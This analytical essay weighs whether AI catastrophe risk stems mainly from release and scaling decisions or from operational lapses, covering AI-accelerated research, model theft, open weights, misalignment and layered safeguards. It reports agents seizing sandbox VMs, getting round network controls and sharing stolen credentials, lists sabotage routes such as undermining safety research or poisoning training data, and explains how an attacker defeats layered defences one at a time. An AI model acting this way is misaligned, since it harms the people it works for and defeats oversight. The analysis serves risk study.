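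Even a large gain in staff productivity may speed up AI progress only modestly, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making staff four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times in early 2026. If the same relationship holds for smaller gains, that would have made AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

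By autumn the effect seemed larger. METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's staff and data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

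The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have had a different cause, training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it began this training in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's speedup was of a similar size, so it may have been getting the same benefit a year later. Reasoning training can produce gains of this kind. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's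 Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The index fits both explanations. Epoch AI, which publishes it, reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The rate jumped once and then held steady, whereas an accelerating loop would keep raising it. But the last record-setting model in that trend, Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026, so the trend can't show whether progress sped up later in the year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also warns that index points, like IQ points, aren't equal steps of ability, so a straight line on the chart could hide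 a real acceleration, and a bend could appear without one.

Anthropic's progress should stay at roughly its new speed if reasoning training gave it a one-off benefit, but should keep getting faster if AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in simulations that its method could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, so it may become clearer during 2027 which explanation is right.

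Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains, and that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress could therefore speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This makes a fast takeoff more plausible, because a shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle. It doesn't show that one will happen, because companies found those algorithms while their computing power for experiments was growing, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

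Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that AI already speeds up AI research, but it can't show whether r is above 1.

### Fewer chances to correct a decision

In a fast takeoff, the most important decision may be whether to let AI systems run AI research. If r is 2, as in the earlier example, the second, third and fourth doublings take about nine months in total. Leaders who discover during that time that they started too early may have only one or two more models to correct the mistake. Anthropic published a scenario in June in which losing control of AI does not require an operational lapse such as a leak or a misconfigured server. AI systems fully automate their own improvement, and rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

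Leaders may already be facing this decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI plausibly doubles the speed of overall progress relative to the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

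Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of such concerns. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. That would give staff time to test a model before it helps build its successor.

### Lapses that cost more

A fast takeoff also makes operational lapses more harmful. If AI progress ran ten times as fast, OpenAI's 23-day delay would cover as much progress as about 230 days at today's rate. The table applies the same calculation to two other cases from 2026.

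| Delay | Actual length | Equivalent at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June alert to its attribution of the attack | 23 days | About 230 days |
| Anthropic's January incident to its discovery | About 7 months | Nearly 6 years |
| OpenAI's new time limit for resolving a serious warning | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

To keep the equivalent delay at 23 days, OpenAI would have had to identify its agents in a little over two days. That might be possible, since faster AI progress would also produce better monitors. Some harms would still take as long as they do now, because an attacker building a weapon would have to wait for deliveries and laboratory work. The danger is greatest for lapses inside the AI company, where an undetected misaligned model could spend the equivalent of 230 days working on its successors.

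Faster AI progress can make lapses more dangerous without strengthening the operations view. If a fast takeoff made the response in the joint route three times as likely to fail, the risk from that route would rise from 1% to 3%, but preventing either the decision or the lapse would still eliminate that risk.

A fast takeoff could shift the mixed case towards either view. That case had a 2% risk from decisions alone, 0.5% from lapses alone and 1% from both together. Suppose a fast takeoff doubled the risk from decisions alone and tripled the other two. Preventing dangerous decisions would then remove 82% of the risk, down from 86%, while preventing lapses would remove 53%, up from 43%. If the risk from decisions alone instead rose fivefold, to 10%, and the other two still tripled, preventing dangerous decisions would remove 90% and preventing lapses 31%. A fast takeoff therefore favours the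 decision view only if it increases the danger of well-executed bad decisions more than the danger of lapses. That is plausible if nobody can reliably align the systems that AI researchers build, because careful execution wouldn't help.

### More time and longer exposure

A slow takeoff gives companies time to learn from both kinds of mistake. A board can reverse a policy after a frightening release, and a security team can rebuild a network. But companies also have to protect dangerous models for longer. If thieves have a 5% chance of stealing an important model each year, the chance of at least one theft is

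1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% over two years, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% over ten.

The yearly chance of theft will probably change. If companies used the first three years to improve their security and cut the yearly chance to 1%, the chance over ten years would be about 20%. In a fast takeoff, a state might try much harder to steal a model because it considered the model so valuable. At 20% a year, the chance of a theft over two years would be 36%. A slow takeoff also makes most thefts less serious, because a stolen model is soon out of date.

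A slow takeoff lengthens exposure to bad release decisions as well as to theft. If five companies each launched four frontier models a year, and each launch had a 0.1% chance of disaster, the total chance would be about 4% over two years and 18% over ten. Which risk grows faster depends on whether leaders or security teams learn more from experience. Learning is easier for security teams in one respect, because attacks give them frequent feedback, whereas leaders may learn little from a risky launch that happened to go well.

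### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is six months ahead of its rivals could spend four of those months testing and aligning a model and still launch first. A country can do the same if its companies are ahead of those abroad. This is why the leader in the race model chooses more safety when it is further ahead.

The leading company's lead might suddenly shrink from six months to a few weeks if a rival steals its newest weights. Executives who had planned four months of safety work would then have to decide whether to continue it. The theft would be an operational lapse if the company had meant to stop such an attacker, but it could cause a catastrophe by changing a later decision.

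A rival that steals a model may not keep up with the leader for long, because it also needs the computers to run many copies and the know-how to build the next version. A leader with much more computing power might pull ahead again, but Kaplan's figures suggest that a rival may need less computing power than many people assumed. A fast takeoff also makes the loss from a theft larger. At ten times today's speed, a six-month lead represents five years of progress at today's rate, and a thief could copy all of it at once.

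### A theft and a vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes both a theft and a decisive choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, because the company's security can't keep out a determined state. By autumn, a Chinese company is only a couple of months behind OpenBrain.

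OpenBrain's later model, Agent-4, makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a 23-day delay would span more than three years of progress. Researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers replace Agent-4 with models they can monitor, and humans stay in control.

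In "AI 2027", China steals OpenBrain's model in both endings, so the committee's vote on whether to slow down makes the difference between survival and extinction. But China's closeness is the main argument for carrying on, and the committee would have had a much easier choice without the theft. OpenBrain's leaders had also kept building models that they couldn't protect from states, which was itself a scaling decision. The story shows how the causes could interact, but it isn't evidence of how often they would. It was written with a committee vote as the turning point, and could have been written so that better security prevented the crisis.

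In late 2025, the *AI 2027* team published a new forecasting model and moved their estimate for the full automation of coding from 2027 to around the early 2030s. Newer evidence suggests faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the twofold speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline. If the later dates had been right, companies would have had several more years to secure their models before a theft mattered this much.

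### Who is willing to slow down

A lead over competitors only helps if someone is willing to use the extra time to make AI safer. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out four plans for reducing misalignment risk, each for a different level of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
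| B | The US government, by helping American companies to extend their lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | Much of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small group of employees at a company that is mostly unwilling | Very little |

Model theft would do the most damage to Plans B and C, which depend on staying ahead. It would matter less for safety in Plan D, because it would take away time the company wasn't going to use. Most of the risk in that plan would come from the leaders' unwillingness to slow down. Plan A doesn't need one side to stay ahead, but it has to last about ten years, during which someone outside the agreement could steal a model.

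Kokotajlo has estimated how likely developers and governments are to slow down to different degrees. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Kokotajlo revised these estimates after the Pacing the Frontier letter in July 2026, becoming substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo stressed that the numbers were guesses. Mowshowitz expects developers to avoid the most reckless course, but doubts that they will often be willing to "burn the lead" completely. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this expectation, since it was a real sacrifice but shorter than even the smallest lead in Plan C.

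Companies could slow down further without stopping work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. If the company's total computing power stayed the same, capabilities research would have about 70% less of it.

An international slowdown would be harder to enforce if small computing clusters were enough to train dangerous models. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group, relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to use the latest algorithms, so that companies can publish these safely. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations undermines this plan, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use the latest algorithms, if they aren't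 already. Another commenter replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models but not all, and that the strongest may have used more. If backslashN is right, companies taking part in a slowdown would have to keep their best algorithms secret for years, so the success of a decision to slow down would depend heavily on operational security.

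## Why misuse and misalignment point to different causes

Keeping weights and algorithms secret does more to prevent misuse than misalignment, because a terrorist first has to get hold of a dangerous model, while a misaligned model may already be running inside the company that built it. Two people who agree about how careless AI companies are could still disagree about whether release and scaling decisions or operational lapses matter more, because they fear different kinds of harm.

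### Four routes to catastrophe

The table gives one invented route for each combination of harm and cause.

| | Decision | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A company sells access to a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen. Its leaders know that the filters miss some requests, but launch anyway. A customer gets past the filters and starts a pandemic. | A company keeps a similar model for vetted biologists. A criminal group steals the weights through a server that nobody had updated, trains away the refusals and sells copies. A buyer starts a pandemic. |
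| Misalignment | A company trains a model that hides its real goals. The model passes its tests, and leaders put it in charge of most of their research. It shapes its successors until people can't control them. | A company suspects that a model is misaligned and keeps it in a sandbox for study. An engineer leaves a network connection open, and the model copies itself to computers the company can't reach. |

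Better security would have blocked the two routes that involve a lapse but not the other two, because security worked as planned in those. The real incidents of summer 2026 most resembled the sandbox escape.

Leaders have to build a dangerous model before anyone can steal it or let it escape. A security lapse then adds more misuse risk when criminals have fewer alternatives to the model, and more misalignment risk when the model could do less harm without escaping.

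### What a theft adds

Stealing a frontier model makes the world more dangerous only if the thief couldn't soon have got an equally useful model some other way. If anyone will be able to download one next month, a thief who sells copies today brings the danger forward by only a month.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% for each month that dangerous people have a model of a certain capability. If open-weight models take g months to match a new frontier model, and the theft happens t months after the company finishes it, the theft adds a risk of about

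0.2% × (g − t),

or nothing if t is greater than g. With a gap of three months, a theft on the first day adds 0.6%, and a theft two months later adds 0.2%.

The best open-weight models are currently about three months behind closed models in general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. On a different index, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

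The gap may be wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months from the performance of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At six and a half months, a theft on the first day would add 1.3%. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an earlier Z.ai model, released in June, had a narrower gap for hacking than overall. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed model from February at hacking, but only one from the previous December overall. In both estimates, the advantage lasts for months rather than years.

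### Why a theft could matter more than the gap suggests

A thief inside a company's network can take models that the public has never used. Raschka compares open-weight models only with public ones, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff use heavily and that it has no plans to sell. Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index. The gap was larger on a test of finding the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

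If a company's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one, and open-weight models were three months behind the public one, criminals who stole the internal model would get its capabilities six months before open-weight models caught up. Stealing the public model would give them a three-month lead.

The thief also gets a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The two differ in the filters that Anthropic runs around those weights. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, so a theft can be dangerous even if the company already sells the model to the public.

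Nobody knows how much damage criminals could do in a few months with a model like that. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated 30 October, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by this but was nervous. Researchers had just disclosed so many critical software flaws that people were calling the month "Black October".

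GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of Lambert's claim because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 arrived. By then they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done that work. The first months are probably the most dangerous, so a short gap may understate the harm of an early theft.

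A head start may help defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer.

### Releasing the weights on purpose

An open-weight release gives everyone the weights a thief would otherwise have to steal, and later security improvements cannot undo it. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model in these skills by letting it practise. It gave selected security partners early access, then published the weights under a licence that lets people use and alter them freely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

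Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Critics told reporters Baptista and Chen that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and modify a model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

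Open-weight releases greatly reduce how much security can do to prevent misuse. Take the two years after a company finishes a dangerous model, with the same 0.2% monthly risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals the model on the first day, and open-weight models catch up after three months.

| | Risk from theft | Risk from open-weight models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up | 20% × 3 × 0.2% = 0.12% | 21 × 0.2% = 4.2% | 4.32% |
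| Nobody releases such a model openly | 20% × 24 × 0.2% = 0.96% | 0 | 0.96% |

Perfect security would remove only about 3% of the risk if open-weight models catch up, but all of it if nobody released one. The example assumes a stolen copy is as easy to get as a free download, which probably exaggerates the danger from theft.

Governments may make the most important decisions about release, as with scaling, because if Z.ai had not published its model, another company might have published a similar one a month later.

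In July, however, 235 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Microsoft shepherded the letter, and OpenAI added its name later. The signatories wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and argued that outside researchers can find and fix problems in models they can examine.

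Z.ai argued that small security teams and free software developers need advanced defensive tools as much as the companies on Anthropic's list do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) stresses ownership. In East Africa, for instance, farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf using a model small enough to run on a phone, even with no signal.

In the example, withholding the model cuts the risk by more than three-quarters, even with a 20% chance that thieves steal it. The argument about small security teams is stronger, because the calculation leaves out the attacks that those teams would prevent with an open-weight model. Mozilla's farmers don't need a model that can break into a well-defended network, so their case counts against banning all open weights, but not against limiting the most dangerous ones. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. According to Mozilla, the US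 government considered one in 2026 and decided against it.

The size of the gap also depends partly on operations. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic tries to make this harder by having a small model paraphrase some of the text that Claude writes between steps of a task. In its tests, defences of this kind clearly reduced what a copier gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls these defences "not yet highly robust". If they failed, open-weight models could catch up sooner without anyone stealing weights.

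### Misalignment behind perfect security

Security is designed to stop intruders from breaking in and models from escaping. It doesn't help much if a misaligned model can cause damage with access the company deliberately gave it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It called such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as senior employees get, depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well the company monitored them. Leaders choose how much supervision models get.

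By April, Anthropic was closer to the second case. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent. The model couldn't change who had access to what, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things that worried Anthropic. The company wrote that it couldn't rule out any of these routes to harm based on the model's limited permissions alone.

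Anthropic's August list has eight such routes. In one, the model copies itself to outside computers, and in another it keeps an unauthorised copy running inside the company. Better security could block both. In the other six, the model could do the harm through its ordinary work:

- doing safety research badly across the board
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding flaws in code to help a later model
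- corrupting later models' training data
- sabotaging research at another AI developer that uses it
- distorting decisions at a government that uses it

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's main model would try to sabotage its safety research, and a 30% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is 2% × 30% = 0.6%, no matter how well the company protects its weights and sandboxes. Better training could reduce the 2%, and closer monitoring or giving the model less authority could reduce the 30%.

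The operations view still partly applies here because monitoring is an operational task. If someone mistakenly switched off a monitor that would have caught the sabotage, the main cause is a lapse. But if leaders gave the model more authority than the monitor could cover even when working as designed, their decision is the main cause.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic has published four ratings of the risk from misalignment in its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contained the first.

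| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The change in April is the most useful for comparing decisions with lapses. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, but rated the risk higher because the model was more capable and worked more independently. Both differences resulted from leaders' decisions. Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were dangerous in a model of that ability, but wrote that the same standard of care wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

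Anthropic made the August increase as a precaution after the hacking incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Those arguments consist of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, and Anthropic concedes that many of the others would fail if this one were wrong. Anthropic also claims that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds.

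Mowshowitz leans toward rating the risk "medium", though he acknowledges that the labels aren't strictly defined. He doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because it overlooked the open internet access in its hacking tests. He also found that Anthropic's ratings are inconsistent, because it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" but the total risk as lower still, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

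Outside reviewers have given Anthropic's risk ratings mixed support. METR agreed with the 2025 rating but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for a related danger, AI that automates research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review appeared without redactions.

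The ratings are therefore better evidence of what worries Anthropic than of how large the risk is. Even so, Anthropic kept using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily while it raised the rating. According to Mowshowitz, it did take one precaution with Model 2, which was to use it at first only in parts of the company with better controls. That was a release decision, even though it involved no customers.

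### Leaders who want power for themselves

A well-secured model that does exactly what its owners want could still cause a catastrophe if the owners want to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to take over a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

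Davidson et al. describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to one person. An executive might secretly train a model to serve the executive's interests, and that loyalty might still be present in later models once the army and civil service depended on them. A group might also gain an advantage just by having sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

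Planting a secret loyalty in an AI model is misuse, because people intend the harm, and it usually starts with a decision by the company's leaders. But an engineer who planted one against the company's wishes would be exploiting a lapse in its internal security. Anthropic's February report raises a related concern, that fast AI-driven research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries.

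Strong secrecy can make a seizure of power easier. If only five people know what a company's newest model can do, its other employees, the courts and the legislature can't object to how those five use it. A large lead over open-weight models protects the public from terrorists, but it also increases the danger of a seizure of power. A group that is secretly two years ahead has far more time to use its advantage before others catch up than a group that is three months ahead. This is the best argument in the open-weights letter, whose signatories warned against letting a few providers control critical technology.

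A company can have strong security without secrecy, however. It can protect its weights from thieves and prevent anyone from retraining a model alone, while still telling outsiders what its models can do and who may use them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend strong information security partly because it makes secret loyalties harder to plant. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single group can use them unopposed.

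### Which beliefs favour which view

Someone who worries mostly about misuse has more reason to favour the operations view if nobody releases dangerous open-weight models. Suppose that preventing every lapse would remove 60% of the risk from misuse in that case, but only 5% if open-weight models soon catch up. Suppose it would also remove 20% of the risk from misalignment, because most of that risk comes from models that leaders have given wide authority. The table shows how much of the total risk would disappear under these invented figures.

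| | Open-weight models soon catch up | Nobody releases dangerous open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the risk is misuse | 8% | 52% |
| 80% of the risk is misalignment | 17% | 28% |

A person would attribute more than half of the catastrophic risk to operational lapses only if they feared misuse most and expected dangerous models to stay closed. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones, even that person should worry more about the publication of weights than about their theft.

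Someone who worries mostly about misalignment could still favour the operations view if they expect leaders to give powerful models very little authority. Most of the danger would then come from escapes and faulty monitors. If preventing lapses removed 70% of the misalignment risk instead of 20%, the two figures in the bottom row would rise to 57% and 68%. Anyone who thinks nobody can contain a sufficiently capable model would reject the 70% assumption, because even careful staff would fail.

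Conditions in late 2026 support the view that release and scaling decisions are the main source of both misuse and misalignment risk, because open-weight models follow the leading closed models within months and companies already rely heavily on their newest models. If governments stopped the most dangerous open-weight releases and companies kept tight limits on what their models could do, total risk would fall, but operational lapses would account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

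## Whether several layers of defence multiply their protection

AI companies usually rely on several safeguards, both for models that do important work and for dangerous models under test. If each safeguard catches most of what the others miss, a company might be able to run quite dangerous models safely as long as its staff keep the safeguards working. But if one event can defeat them all, adding safeguards helps much less, and the decision to build the model matters more.

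Engineers in other fields also rely on defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists versions from chemical plants, nuclear weapon design and aviation, where it is called the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is like a slice with holes in it, and an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

### Five independent layers

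Suppose a company relies on five safeguards: the model's training, its standing instructions, a filter on dangerous requests, a sandbox, and a monitor that alerts staff. Each one misses 10% of the failures it should stop. If the misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all five miss the same failure is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The 10% is illustrative, as are the other rates in these calculations unless a source is given. In this example, five mediocre safeguards protect as well as one extremely good one, which is why the approach is attractive.

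The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, compares layered defences with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections although none works perfectly. Some of the layers it describes are outside the AI company, such as controls on the chemicals an attacker would need for a biological weapon. According to the report, layered defences are likely to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less against broad effects on society.

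### One cause that defeats every layer

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common-cause failures. Let Q be the chance that a layer fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause affecting every layer. With n layers, the chance that they all fail is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

If Q is 10% and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Adding layers shrinks the second term but leaves the first at 1%.

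| Layers | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance that all fail if β is 10% | Chance that the last layer fails once the others have, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 99% |

With the shared cause of failure, five layers let through about 1 failure in 100, compared with 1 in 100,000 if they were independent. Going from three layers to five reduces failures by a factor of 100 if the layers are independent, but by only about 7% with the shared cause. To get within a factor of two of the result for independent layers, the company would have to reduce the shared failures to 1 in 10,000.

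The model is crude, because real common causes often defeat two or three layers and leave the rest working. Nobody has measured β for AI safeguards either. But plausible common causes are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, which could defeat the AI's own refusals and its input and output filters together, since each safeguard checks only a harmless piece. Stealing the weights bypasses even more safeguards, because the thief can run the AI without any of the company's filters, monitors or account bans.

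### Thousands of chances to fail

A small risk per run adds up when a company runs a test many times. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past every layer, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99999^141,006 ≈ 76%.

Two more independent layers would cut this to about 1.4%. But at 1 failure in 100 runs, the company would have a 50% chance of at least one failure after only 69 runs.

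This calculation assumes that runs fail independently, which is wrong when a fault persists from one run to the next. If somebody leaves a network connection open, it stays open for every run until someone notices, so failures come in clusters. For example, four of the six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations involved the same model attacking the same company. Clustering makes checks before a test much more valuable, because one good check can protect thousands of runs. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.

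### An attacker that keeps looking for holes

The argument so far has assumed that failures are random, but a capable agent can look for them. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, so it is slow to open by guessing. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 50 tries, ten for each dial. Layers of defence have the same weakness if an attacker can defeat them one at a time and keep what it gains from each.

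OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox on 9 July, and a second agent did the same that night. When the second agent tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, but this only delayed it. It then got round the controls through the service that supplied software to the agents.

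The agents also shared what they gained. On 10 July, one found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the message board for others to use. An agent in a later run could therefore start with several steps already done. The calculation for independent runs leaves this out.

OpenAI's report argues that with several independent controls, agents would have to get round all of them simultaneously. That is true only if a failed attempt has consequences. With five layers that each miss 10% of attempts, an agent has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through if an alarm ends the run and staff change the passwords, because it then has to start again from the first layer. If nobody responds, the agent can keep retrying each layer until it gets past, which takes about 50 tries in total. A monitor that can stop a run therefore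 adds more protection than its own 10% miss rate suggests, because it also limits how many tries an agent gets at the other layers.

People attacking AI safeguards search for holes too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a project in which volunteers submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers have reduced attackers' success rate, but it remains fairly high, and monitors are less reliable against attacks designed to defeat them.

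### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, applied the same reasoning to risks to the whole species. They describe three broad layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

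p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. With c = 10%, g = 20% and e = 5%, p is 0.1%.

This multiplication works even if the layers share weaknesses, because g and e are conditional probabilities. Each describes how a layer performs against the dangers that got past the earlier ones, which may be much worse than its usual performance. In the beta-factor table, the fifth layer stops 90% of failures on its own but less than 1% of those that get past the other four. A company that multiplies its safeguards' ordinary test scores can therefore overstate their combined protection. It would learn more by testing its monitor only on attacks that had got past the filter.

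Halving any of the three factors halves the total risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor people could halve the most times with a given budget. The cheapest improvements to any one layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three. An exception is a layer that hardly works. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, and the money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

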